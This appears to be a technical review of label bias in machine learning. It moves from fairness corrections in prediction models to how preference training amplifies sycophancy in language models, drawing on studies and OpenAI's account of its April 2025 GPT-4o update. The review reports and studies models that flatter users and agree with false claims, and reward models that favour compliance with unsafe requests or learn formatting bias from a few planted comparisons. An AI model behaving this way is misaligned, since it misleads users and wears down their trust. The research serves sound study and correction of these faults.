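The first term measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for people who are otherwise alike. The second measures how much that spread follows the target. If the spread does not follow the target, or moves in the opposite direction, the right-hand side is positive and the model does better without Z.

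For a single input that enters the prediction linearly, this gives a simpler rule. The developer should drop Z if, among people with the same X, it is related to the target in the opposite direction from its relation to the label, or not related to the target at all:

E[Cov(Y, Z|X)] = 0, or E[Cov(Y, Z|X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z|X)] have opposite signs.

Neighbourhood can meet this condition, because people from heavily policed areas may offend less than others with the same arrest record but still be arrested more.

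A developer can measure how neighbourhood relates to arrests but has to judge how it relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored that judgement with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They kept the real rearrests as labels and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. A model that used only age and past arrests predicted offending better than one that also used neighbourhood if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. Including neighbourhood improved the predictions if people from those areas were sufficiently more likely to offend.

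The result was clearer in the hospital data, where Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical cost, using synthetic data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They counted how many of the highest-scoring patients went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The smaller model identified more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients, although both models were trained on the same biased label.

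This comparison removed 22 predictors at once, so it does not show that each of them did harm. One of them, age, might well have been useful. A developer with even a small set of reference labels could test the doubtful inputs separately.

Dropping an input also leaves much of the error in place. If the predictor in the disease example can't tell the groups apart, it gives everyone a risk of 15% when the true rate is 20%. In the diabetes data, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that leaving out insurance status was better than including it, but the model still underestimated risk. Their measurement model did better than either. Leaving out an input is easier, however, because it requires only a rough judgement about one relationship, while the measurement model required good estimates of how many cases doctors miss.

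### Restricting inputs to expert criteria

The exclusion rule tests inputs that a developer already suspects. Text embeddings describe each applicant with about 1,000 numbers, and nobody can say what most of them mean. Isley and colleagues therefore kept only the information that admissions staff said mattered, instead of looking for inputs to exclude.

The researchers based a rubric of 396 items on the programme's scoring guide. Of these, 335 came from transcripts, 39 from reference letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. Typical items were the grade in a microeconomics course, the strength of a referee's endorsement and the years someone had worked in a given sector. A language model read each application and filled in the items. When scores from early versions of the scoring model differed widely from the staff's scores, the researchers went back to find what they had missed.

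Gender was much harder to infer from the rubric. A model trained to predict it had an AUC of 61.7%, compared with 99.6% for the embeddings and 81.3% for embeddings of redacted documents. When Isley and colleagues trained admissions models on scores that they had biased towards men, the rubric models gave male and female versions of an application almost the same score, however large the bias. The classes these models admitted were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest scores before the bias was added.

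One alternative, redacting names and pronouns, left enough other clues for a model to relearn the bias. Another, orthogonalisation, adjusts the embeddings until they no longer correlate with gender, which pushes the model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants. This disadvantages women if the women who apply are better qualified on average, as they seem to have been here.

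Marginalisation was the most surprising failure. It scores both the male and the female version of each application and takes a weighted average, so changing the name can't change the result. But even with the original scores, the embedding model had favoured women by 0.64 points, probably because gender was a proxy for qualifications that the embeddings had missed. Marginalisation removed this advantage. It admitted fewer women than the rubric did, and the women it admitted had lower scores.

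Adding the embeddings to the rubric made predictions of the biased scores more accurate and predictions of the original scores less accurate, as one would expect from the exclusion theorem. The embeddings added a lot of information about gender but little about an applicant's merit beyond what the rubric already provided.

The main test favored the rubric because it treated the staff's scores as the truth, and the rubric came from the guide the staff used to give those scores. Isley and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test that used students' grades in first-year quantitative courses as the target. The rubric models again chose better students than the embedding models did, although these grades existed only for people who had been admitted and enrolled.

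A rubric gives little protection when the labels are biased on one of its criteria, as in the version of the experiment that rewarded certain majors. When the reward was large enough, the rubric models picked weaker classes than even the embedding models did. An evaluator should therefore ask the experts whether past assessors weighed each criterion properly, as well as whether it belongs in the rubric.

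### Reweighting the examples

Some corrections start from an assumption about the overall distribution of the true labels. If the developer assumes that two groups have the same rate of disease, a lower recorded rate in one group is a sign of missed cases, and that group's positive examples should get more weight.

In group B, 120 people have positive labels and 880 have negative ones. If each positive counts as 1.83 people, the weighted total is 220 positives out of 1,100, which is 20%. To choose this weight, the developer has to know that the true rate is 20%. Matching B to the recorded rate in A would raise B's rate to only 18%, because doctors miss some cases in A too.

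*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* presents an automatic method for weighting training examples to correct for biased labels. The method trains a model and checks whether it predicts positives at the same rate for each group. If a group's rate is too low, the method raises the weight of that group's positive examples, lowers the weight of its negative ones, and trains again. The method assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen standard of fairness, here equal rates, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as labels with that amount of bias can be.

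In one experiment, researchers changed the labels of a random 20% of training images of handwritten digits to "2". A model trained on these labels classified 88.2% of test images correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. But the researchers had set the algorithm to answer "2" a tenth of the time, which was the true share, and developers working with data on arrests or diagnoses seldom know the true share.

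Results on real data are harder to interpret. On the COMPAS records, reweighting almost removed the disparity in positive predictions between groups, but the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. Errors were measured against recorded rearrests, and those labels may themselves need correcting, so we cannot tell whether the predictions got worse.

Reweighting also corrects probabilities less accurately than the error-rate formula when doctors miss cases at random. A patient in B with a true risk of 90% has a 54% chance of a positive label. Dividing by 0.6 restores the 90%, but weighting positives by 1.83 raises the prediction only to 68%. A prediction of 68% may be enough to classify the patient correctly, but not to decide who is most urgent.

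### Fairness constraints

A fairness constraint makes a model treat groups alike in some respect during training. Three constraints are common. Equal opportunity requires the model to find the same share of positive cases in each group. Equalised odds also requires it to wrongly flag the same share of negative cases in each group. Demographic parity requires it to flag the same share of each group overall.

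Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that when the labels are biased, such a constraint can lead the learner back to the most accurate classifier, even though people usually expect these constraints to reduce accuracy. Whether it does so depends on the constraint. The table shows how a perfect predictor, which flags all 200 sick people in each group and nobody else, would appear to perform when checked against the recorded diagnoses.

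| Measured on the recorded labels | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive cases found | 180 of 180 (100%) | 120 of 120 (100%) |
| Share of negative cases flagged | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 80 of 880 (9.1%) |
| Share of everyone flagged | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

Measured against the biased labels, the perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalised odds, because 80 of its correct findings in B look like false alarms. A developer who required equalised odds would therefore reject it.

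Equal opportunity also discourages the learner from flagging nobody in B. Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong about one person in five, and 60% of the positive cases in B have negative labels. Among the people in B whom this classifier flags, 80% are truly positive but only 32% have a positive label, so an unconstrained learner would match the recorded labels best by flagging nobody in B. Under equal opportunity, it would then have to flag nobody in A either, and so would get many of A's accurate labels wrong.

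This works only if A is large enough. With r for B's share of the population, η for the error rate of the best classifier and ν for the share of B's positives with negative labels, Blum and Stangl prove that the learner recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.36 if B makes up 25% of the population, so the constraint works. If B makes up 70%, the left side is −0.07, and the learner flags nobody in either group.

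The proof also assumes that the groups truly have equal rates and are equally easy to predict. Without equal rates, even the best classifier may break the constraint. Suppose it is again wrong about one person in five in each group, but flags half of A and only a fifth of B. It finds 80% of the positive cases in A and 50% of those in B, so equal opportunity would rule it out. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result to other kinds of data and classifier, but the most accurate classifier must still be fair already.

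#### When a constraint on biased labels backfires

Blum and Stangl consider only errors that turn true positives into negatives. Wang and colleagues studied errors in both directions and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They flipped 30% of women's labels in income data and required the model to find the same share of recorded positives among women as among men. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels had not been changed, and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women.

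The two results are compatible. When errors go both ways, some of the recorded positives in the affected group are really negatives. A good model won't flag these, so it seems to find too few positives in that group. If the groups are otherwise identical and the model treats them alike, the gap closes only if the model flags true positives and true negatives equally often, which makes it useless. Evaluators should therefore check whether the labels contain false positives before relying on equal opportunity.

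Wang and colleagues also propose a corrected constraint, but its formula is unreliable. It assumes that a prediction has no further connection with the true label once the recorded label is known, which is false of any predictor that can recognise the disease. For the perfect predictor in group B, the formula gives a detection rate of 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 9.1%, or 64%, when the predictor has found everyone. Simple counting works better. The number of sick people among those the model flags is

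(flagged people with a positive label − f × all flagged people) / (c − f).

In B, this gives 120 / 0.6, or all 200. This assumes that the flagged patients have the same error rates as the rest of their group.

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2023) also find that training on biased data can lead to serious violations of equalised odds, and that naively applying a fairness constraint can make a model both less useful and less fair. They report that demographic parity can be more robust to biased data, but Blum and Stangl list it as inadequate.

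Liao and Naghizadeh seem to have the stronger argument when wrong labels are the only problem. Demographic parity is calculated from how many people the model flags, without using their labels, so wrong labels can't distort the check, and the perfect predictor in the table passes it. Blum and Stangl's failure case comes from people missing from the data. If half the positive cases in B never enter the dataset, a perfect predictor flags a smaller share of B than of A. Demographic parity still makes sense as a correction only if the true rates are equal; otherwise, it removes a real difference.

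Reweighting can also fail when people are missing from the data. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of each group is truly positive. If B has 400 people, 100 are positive. If two thirds of the negative cases drop out of the data and half of the positive cases get negative labels, 200 people remain, 50 of them with positive labels. The recorded rate is 25%, the same as in A, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half the positive cases have the wrong label. Equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier if A is large enough.

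### Choosing a correction

The rows of the table are ordered from the most information about the target to the least. A developer who qualifies for several rows should normally use the highest one.

| What the evaluator knows | Correction to try | Reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| A better label for the whole training set | Retrain on that label | The better label has a bias of its own |
| Error rates for each group, from a relabelled random sample | Correct the predictions or the training penalty | Errors depend on severity or other details, or corrected risks exceed 100% |
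| A plausible range of error rates | A Bayesian measurement model | The decision changes within the range |
| Which criteria ought to matter | Restrict the inputs to a rubric | Past assessors misjudged one of the criteria |
| That one input has little to do with the target | Leave that input out | Its true effect may be more than half its effect on the label |
| That the groups' true rates are equal | Reweighting, or equal opportunity if labels miss positives but never invent them | The rates may differ, or people may be missing from the data |
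| None of these | Collect reference labels before changing the model | |

The belief in equal rates is near the bottom because it is hard to check. If group B really had a 12% rate of disease and perfect diagnoses, its records would look the same as they do in the example, and reweighting them to 20% would overstate the group's risk by eight percentage points.

Whichever correction developers choose, they need to compare the corrected and uncorrected models on reference labels that they did not use to set the error rates or weights. The uncorrected model would usually score better on the recorded labels, as it did in the disease example, so a developer who relied on held-out recorded labels would reject the right correction.

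## How biased preference labels change a language model

Developers turn raters' votes into a reward and then train a language model to write whatever earns more of it. Because the model is not trained to reproduce the votes, as a predictor is trained to reproduce its labels, it can end up much more skewed than the raters were. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics of both steps in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's belief even when it is false. The same mathematics applies to length, bold type or any other trait of an answer.

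### From votes to rewards

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. In this model, an answer that scores d higher than another wins a rater's vote with probability P = 1/(1 + e^−d), so d = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of the vote. Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. One answer agrees, and the other corrects the mistake. If raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, a reward model that fits their votes scores it ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5, higher than the correction.

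Random label noise can shrink such a gap but not create one. If a tenth of the votes flip at random, 62% becomes 59.6% and the gap falls from 0.49 to 0.39.

A model can agree or disagree in many ways, so Shapira and colleagues define the raters' lean as an average over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer that the starting model might write. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, the average equals the reward gap.

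An evaluator who only counts how often agreeing answers win can wrongly conclude that the reward model favors agreement. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers each beat a typical correction 65% of the time, while the other 20% contain dangerous advice and win only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 53% of all comparisons. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower than corrections on average.

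Real votes may not fit the model at all. No set of scores can represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap still favours agreement if the raters' lean is greater than

ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting votes on these pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, so a lean of 0.5 is safely above it. With an average error of five points, the threshold is 0.56 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

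### From rewards to behaviour

Developers next train the language model to earn a higher average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β means a weaker penalty, so β represents the optimisation pressure. The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

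P_trained(y) = P_start(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. From this formula, Shapira and colleagues derive the change in how common any trait g becomes:

E_trained[g] − E_start[g] = Cov_start(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

A trait therefore increases exactly when it covaries positively with e^(βr) among the answers the starting model would write. Training changes how often the model gives each kind of answer, but only for answers the starting model already had some chance of giving.

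If a model agrees with false claims 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer gets a reward of 0.5 while every correcting answer gets zero, then training at β = 2 gives each agreeing answer a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. Agreement then makes up 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 of a total weight of 0.82 + 0.7 = 1.52, which is 54%. At β = 4 it reaches 76%. In general, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × reward gap).

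| Agreement with false claims before training | Raters choose the agreeing answer | After training, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% of the time | 21% | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 52% of the time | 32% | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| 30% | 62% of the time | 41% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 62% of the time | 2% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

Raters who choose agreement 62% of the time can produce a model that agrees with 96% of false claims. Even a 52% to 48% preference for agreement, which an audit of a few hundred votes would probably miss, raises agreement from 30% to 45% at the highest pressure in the table.

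Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is so confident in its own knowledge that it rarely goes along with the user. This is reassuring only under weak pressure. In the last row, a model that starts out agreeing with 1% of false claims agrees with 7% at β = 4 and 36% at β = 8.

### Rare answers with very high rewards

The table uses a single reward for each type of answer, but real rewards vary within a type. Because the weight on an answer grows exponentially with its reward, a few answers with unusually high rewards can dominate the result.

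Suppose agreeing answers still earn 0.5, while 99% of correcting answers earn zero and the remaining 1% are excellent and earn 2. The average gap narrows only from 0.5 to 0.48. Agreement rises from 30% to 43% at β = 2 but falls from 30% to 9% at β = 4, because the model has learned to write the rare excellent correction.

The reversal can also go the other way, which is more worrying. If every correcting answer earns 0.5, while 1% of agreeing answers earn 2 and the rest earn 0, agreement falls to 19% at β = 2 but rises to 64% at β = 4. A developer who tested the model after a short training run would think that the reward discouraged sycophancy. The sign of the average reward gap reliably shows which way agreement will move only when the pressure is weak. Under stronger pressure, an evaluator has to compare the averages of e^(βr) for the two types of answer.

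A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this method, called best-of-N selection, changes a trait's frequency by

N × Cov_start(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking matters here. If every agreeing answer beats every correcting one, a model that agrees 30% of the time gives at least one agreeing answer in four attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Selection then returns an agreeing answer 76% of the time, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.005.

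### Reward gaps in real reward models

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions with added pressure from the user. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

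The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models gave the correction a higher reward on most prompts, so they had learned something about accuracy as well as about pleasing people.

The researchers then tested whether the gap's sign predicts how behaviour changes. They separated the prompts where agreement received a higher reward from those where correction did, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement with the user rose in the first group and fell in the second. The average gap measured on one model's answers therefore predicted the direction of change in another's, despite the theoretical risk from rare answers. But the same reward model measured the gap and selected the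 answers, so the match is unsurprising.

Researchers compared a public model before and after training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models to maximise a reward. The trained version agreed with users' mistakes more often. The comparison covers only one pair of models and cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the training.

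Shapira and colleagues did not measure how far raters leaned towards agreement in the votes behind these reward models, so the step from votes to reward gap rests on their theorem. They also did not control for style. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident than a correction, and the reward models may have responded to the tone. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, and agreeing with that is hardly a mistake. The reward models were also small by the standards of commercial systems, and the researchers derive an agreement penalty as a remedy but do not test it in this work.

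### How few biased comparisons it takes

A reward model can learn a strong preference from very little data if nothing else in the data contradicts it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took at most 71,600 comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and removed the examples that contained the format they were studying. They then added a few comparisons between two versions of the same answer, one with bold type or a list and one without, and always labelled the formatted version as better.

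Each reward model was then tested on 200 further pairs of answers that differed only in format. A model with no bias toward either format would choose the formatted version half the time.

| Biased comparisons added | Chose the version with bold type | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

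The largest of these doses, at most about 500 comparisons, probably has a stronger effect than 500 careless votes would have in an ordinary dataset. This is because the added answers differed only in format, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, and the rest of the data had no examples to outweigh them. The percentages show how often the formatted version scores higher, but not by how much.

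Zhang and colleagues then used reward models that favoured bold type and lists to train language models. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to write the better one relative to the worse one. They ran DPO once on a fixed set of pairs, and also in rounds, with the reward model scoring the language model's latest answers in each round. Training in rounds made the model use both formats much more. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model was about as biased as the one trained once on 60,000. PPO, which also learns from fresh answers, likewise produced more bias than the single DPO run.

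Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that repeated training keeps finding what the reward model scores highly, and that formatting is easier to change than the quality of an answer. The moving starting point probably contributes too, because each round of the repeated training penalised drift only from the model that the previous round had produced. In the earlier example, three rounds at β = 2 with the same reward would each look like a modest step, but they would raise agreement from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%, the same as a single run at β = 6.

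*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) finds that preference labels can be biased even if a developer recruits raters who always choose the better answer. If the better answers also tend to share an unwanted trait, accurate votes carry that trait into the labels and the reward model.

### Whether preference training is the main cause

Biased votes can make a model sycophantic, but they may not be the main reason real models are. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three families of small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) through every stage of training. Developers train such models first on ordinary text, then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences.

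Yang and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came in a later stage that used no preference labels and rewarded answers a computer could check.

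Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the answers may have carried over bias from that training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the common assumption that sycophancy mostly appears during the preference stage.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger increase at the same stage of OLMo 3. The rate at which the model dropped a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%, compared with a rise from 60.5% to 63.8% on the closest of Yang and colleagues' tests. Blank and colleagues mostly used one-line objections, such as asking whether the model was sure, while the other test used a series of rebuttals that escalated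 to citing sources. The model already gave in to those rebuttals most of the time before preference training, so it had less room to get worse, which may hide a change in how it handles milder pressure. On Tülu 3, both groups found a slight fall.

Blank and colleagues also checked whether a bias towards agreement in the labels could explain the rise. They had a language model rate how far each answer in the OLMo 3 preference data endorsed the user's view. Chosen answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Auditing these labels for sycophancy would therefore not have revealed a problem.

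The bias towards giving in seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. For about half the data, the developers had a large model write one answer and a much smaller model write the other, and always labelled the large model's answer as better without anyone judging the two. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when a user objected. Training on this half alone raised the rate of giving in from 12% to 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on the same pairs, training lowered the rate to 0.6%.

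They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of models. The log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious examples made little difference, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues also have some evidence for this. They measured how strongly each text activated a pattern inside the model associated with sycophantic answers, and the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The pattern may partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the highest-scoring datasets were full of words like "glad" and "fun".

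These results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which describes what happens when a reward favours agreement. The OLMo 3 labels depended on which model wrote the response or on GPT-4.1's judgement, so they are weak evidence about human raters. But they show that a model can become more sycophantic even when the labels don't favour agreement. "The larger model wrote it" is a proxy label for quality, and a model trained on it can acquire the larger model's strengths as well as its faults, including faults that never appear in the training examples.

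Replacing human raters with automated ones does not necessarily remove label bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that when an automated rubric equates being supportive with validating the user or avoiding correction, reinforcement learning can amplify that bias in the trained model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

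OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

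OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

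OpenAI did not publish the weights, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate how a reasonable-looking addition could have this effect. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.2 lower than corrections on the main signal and 0.6 higher on the thumbs signal. With 10% of the weight on thumbs, the combined gap is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.12, and at β = 4 a model that agrees with 30% of false claims falls to 21%. With the same scores but 40% of the weight on thumbs, the gap is +0.12 and the model rises from 30% to 41%. The gap changes sign when the thumbs signal has a quarter of the total weight.

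OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it describes no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The memory feature and the other changes may also have contributed. The episode is consistent with the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but it does not separate the effect of that mechanism from those of the other changes.

The reasons testing did not prevent the release are clearer. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations of skills and behaviour, but none of the checks required before release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it because a small share of users had tried it in a trial and seemed to like it.

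Trials of this kind record thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI was therefore using user approval to check a model it had partly trained to win user approval. Similarly, a predictor that reproduces the errors in its training labels passes a held-out test whose labels contain the same errors. The only evidence from a different process was the testers' unease. OpenAI overruled the testers and later called that decision "the wrong call".

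OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates first with volunteers, and publish known limitations with each update. It did not say in that account whether it would keep the thumbs signal, or how much weight the signal would have.

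## Testing and correcting preference data and reward models

A developer who suspects that raters reward flattery can count how often flattering answers win. But raters may reward traits that nobody has thought to count. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method for finding such traits.

1. Convert both answers in each comparison into text embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network has to reconstruct its input from a handful of active features, so each feature tends to capture one recognisable difference. Movva and colleagues used 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair.
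2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is very active, and ask it to describe the difference, for example "uses emojis". Have another language model apply that description to 300 other pairs, and discard the feature if the results do not track its activity.
3. Estimate how each remaining feature z affects the vote while holding the difference in length ℓ constant:

P(first answer preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bz + cℓ)).

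Sharma and colleagues' regression on hh-rlhf resembles the third step, but they had to choose its 23 features in advance.

The first two steps don't require any votes, so a developer can run them before paying raters. They show which preferences a dataset could reveal. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differ more in content. If both answers in every pair are equally secular, no number of votes will show whether raters prefer secular answers.

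### What raters reward in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, hh-rlhf, PRISM, votes from Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tülu 3 data. Answers that were direct or had structured formatting tended to win across datasets, but most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, after adjusting for length.

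| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
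| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

A flippant joke helps an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurts it on hh-rlhf. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory preferences.

Developers can use these figures to decide where to look, but someone still has to read the examples. Community Alignment's raters appear hostile to sustainability, yet 75% of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The rejected answers that mentioned sustainability mostly did so where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalize every mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

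The features only partly explain the votes, which they predicted with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method is therefore poorly suited to detecting whether raters reward false answers.

The votes against refusals on Chatbot Arena were the clearest safety problem. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winning and losing answers in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the other questions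 did not change significantly.

The gain is large partly because the original votes were so bad for this purpose, and the model trained on the relabelled votes still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment stopped at the reward model, so it does not show how a language model trained on the new reward would behave. The same votes are also used to rank commercial chatbots, and relabelling them moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.

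### Whether an audit predicts what training will change

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) audited Dolci, the preference data from the OLMo 3 project, and then trained a model on it to check their predictions. They took features from inside the model instead of from text embeddings and grouped features that tended to be active together. They compared each group's activity in chosen and rejected answers, looking for topics where the difference was unusually large.

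The predicted changes explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed after training. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may have had little effect.

The audit found that parts of Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests. After preference training, the model refused fewer harmful requests, although it also refused fewer harmless ones. Users could have anticipated the change by reading the data before training.

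The audit found sycophantic answers to physics questions but little other clear sycophancy in the data, which agrees with what Blank and colleagues found in the same project's labels. When Bhalla and colleagues penalised sycophancy during preference training, sycophancy fell only to about its level before that training, and heavier penalties reduced accuracy. A developer can't expect to remove a fault by correcting preference labels if the model has already learned it from example answers.

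### Pairs of answers that differ in one trait

A reward model may learn a weaker or stronger preference than the votes contain, so it needs its own test. In ordinary pairs of answers, jargon may come with length or expertise, and any of the three could cause a high score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore created pairs that differed mainly in one trait. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrote the result to remove the trait. They compared the two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting, such as tidier grammar, would not affect only one answer.

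They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair. Let m be 1 if the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if most of the people preferred it. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|.

Skew is how often the reward model picks the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A developer needs both measures because the reward model can match the human rate while disagreeing with people on every pair. If people pick the vaguer answer in 50 of 100 pairs and the reward model picks it in the other 50, the skew equals the human rate of 50%, but the miscalibration is 100%.

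Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same public preference data, and three commercial language models acting as judges. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models preferred responses with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The commercial judges picked the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

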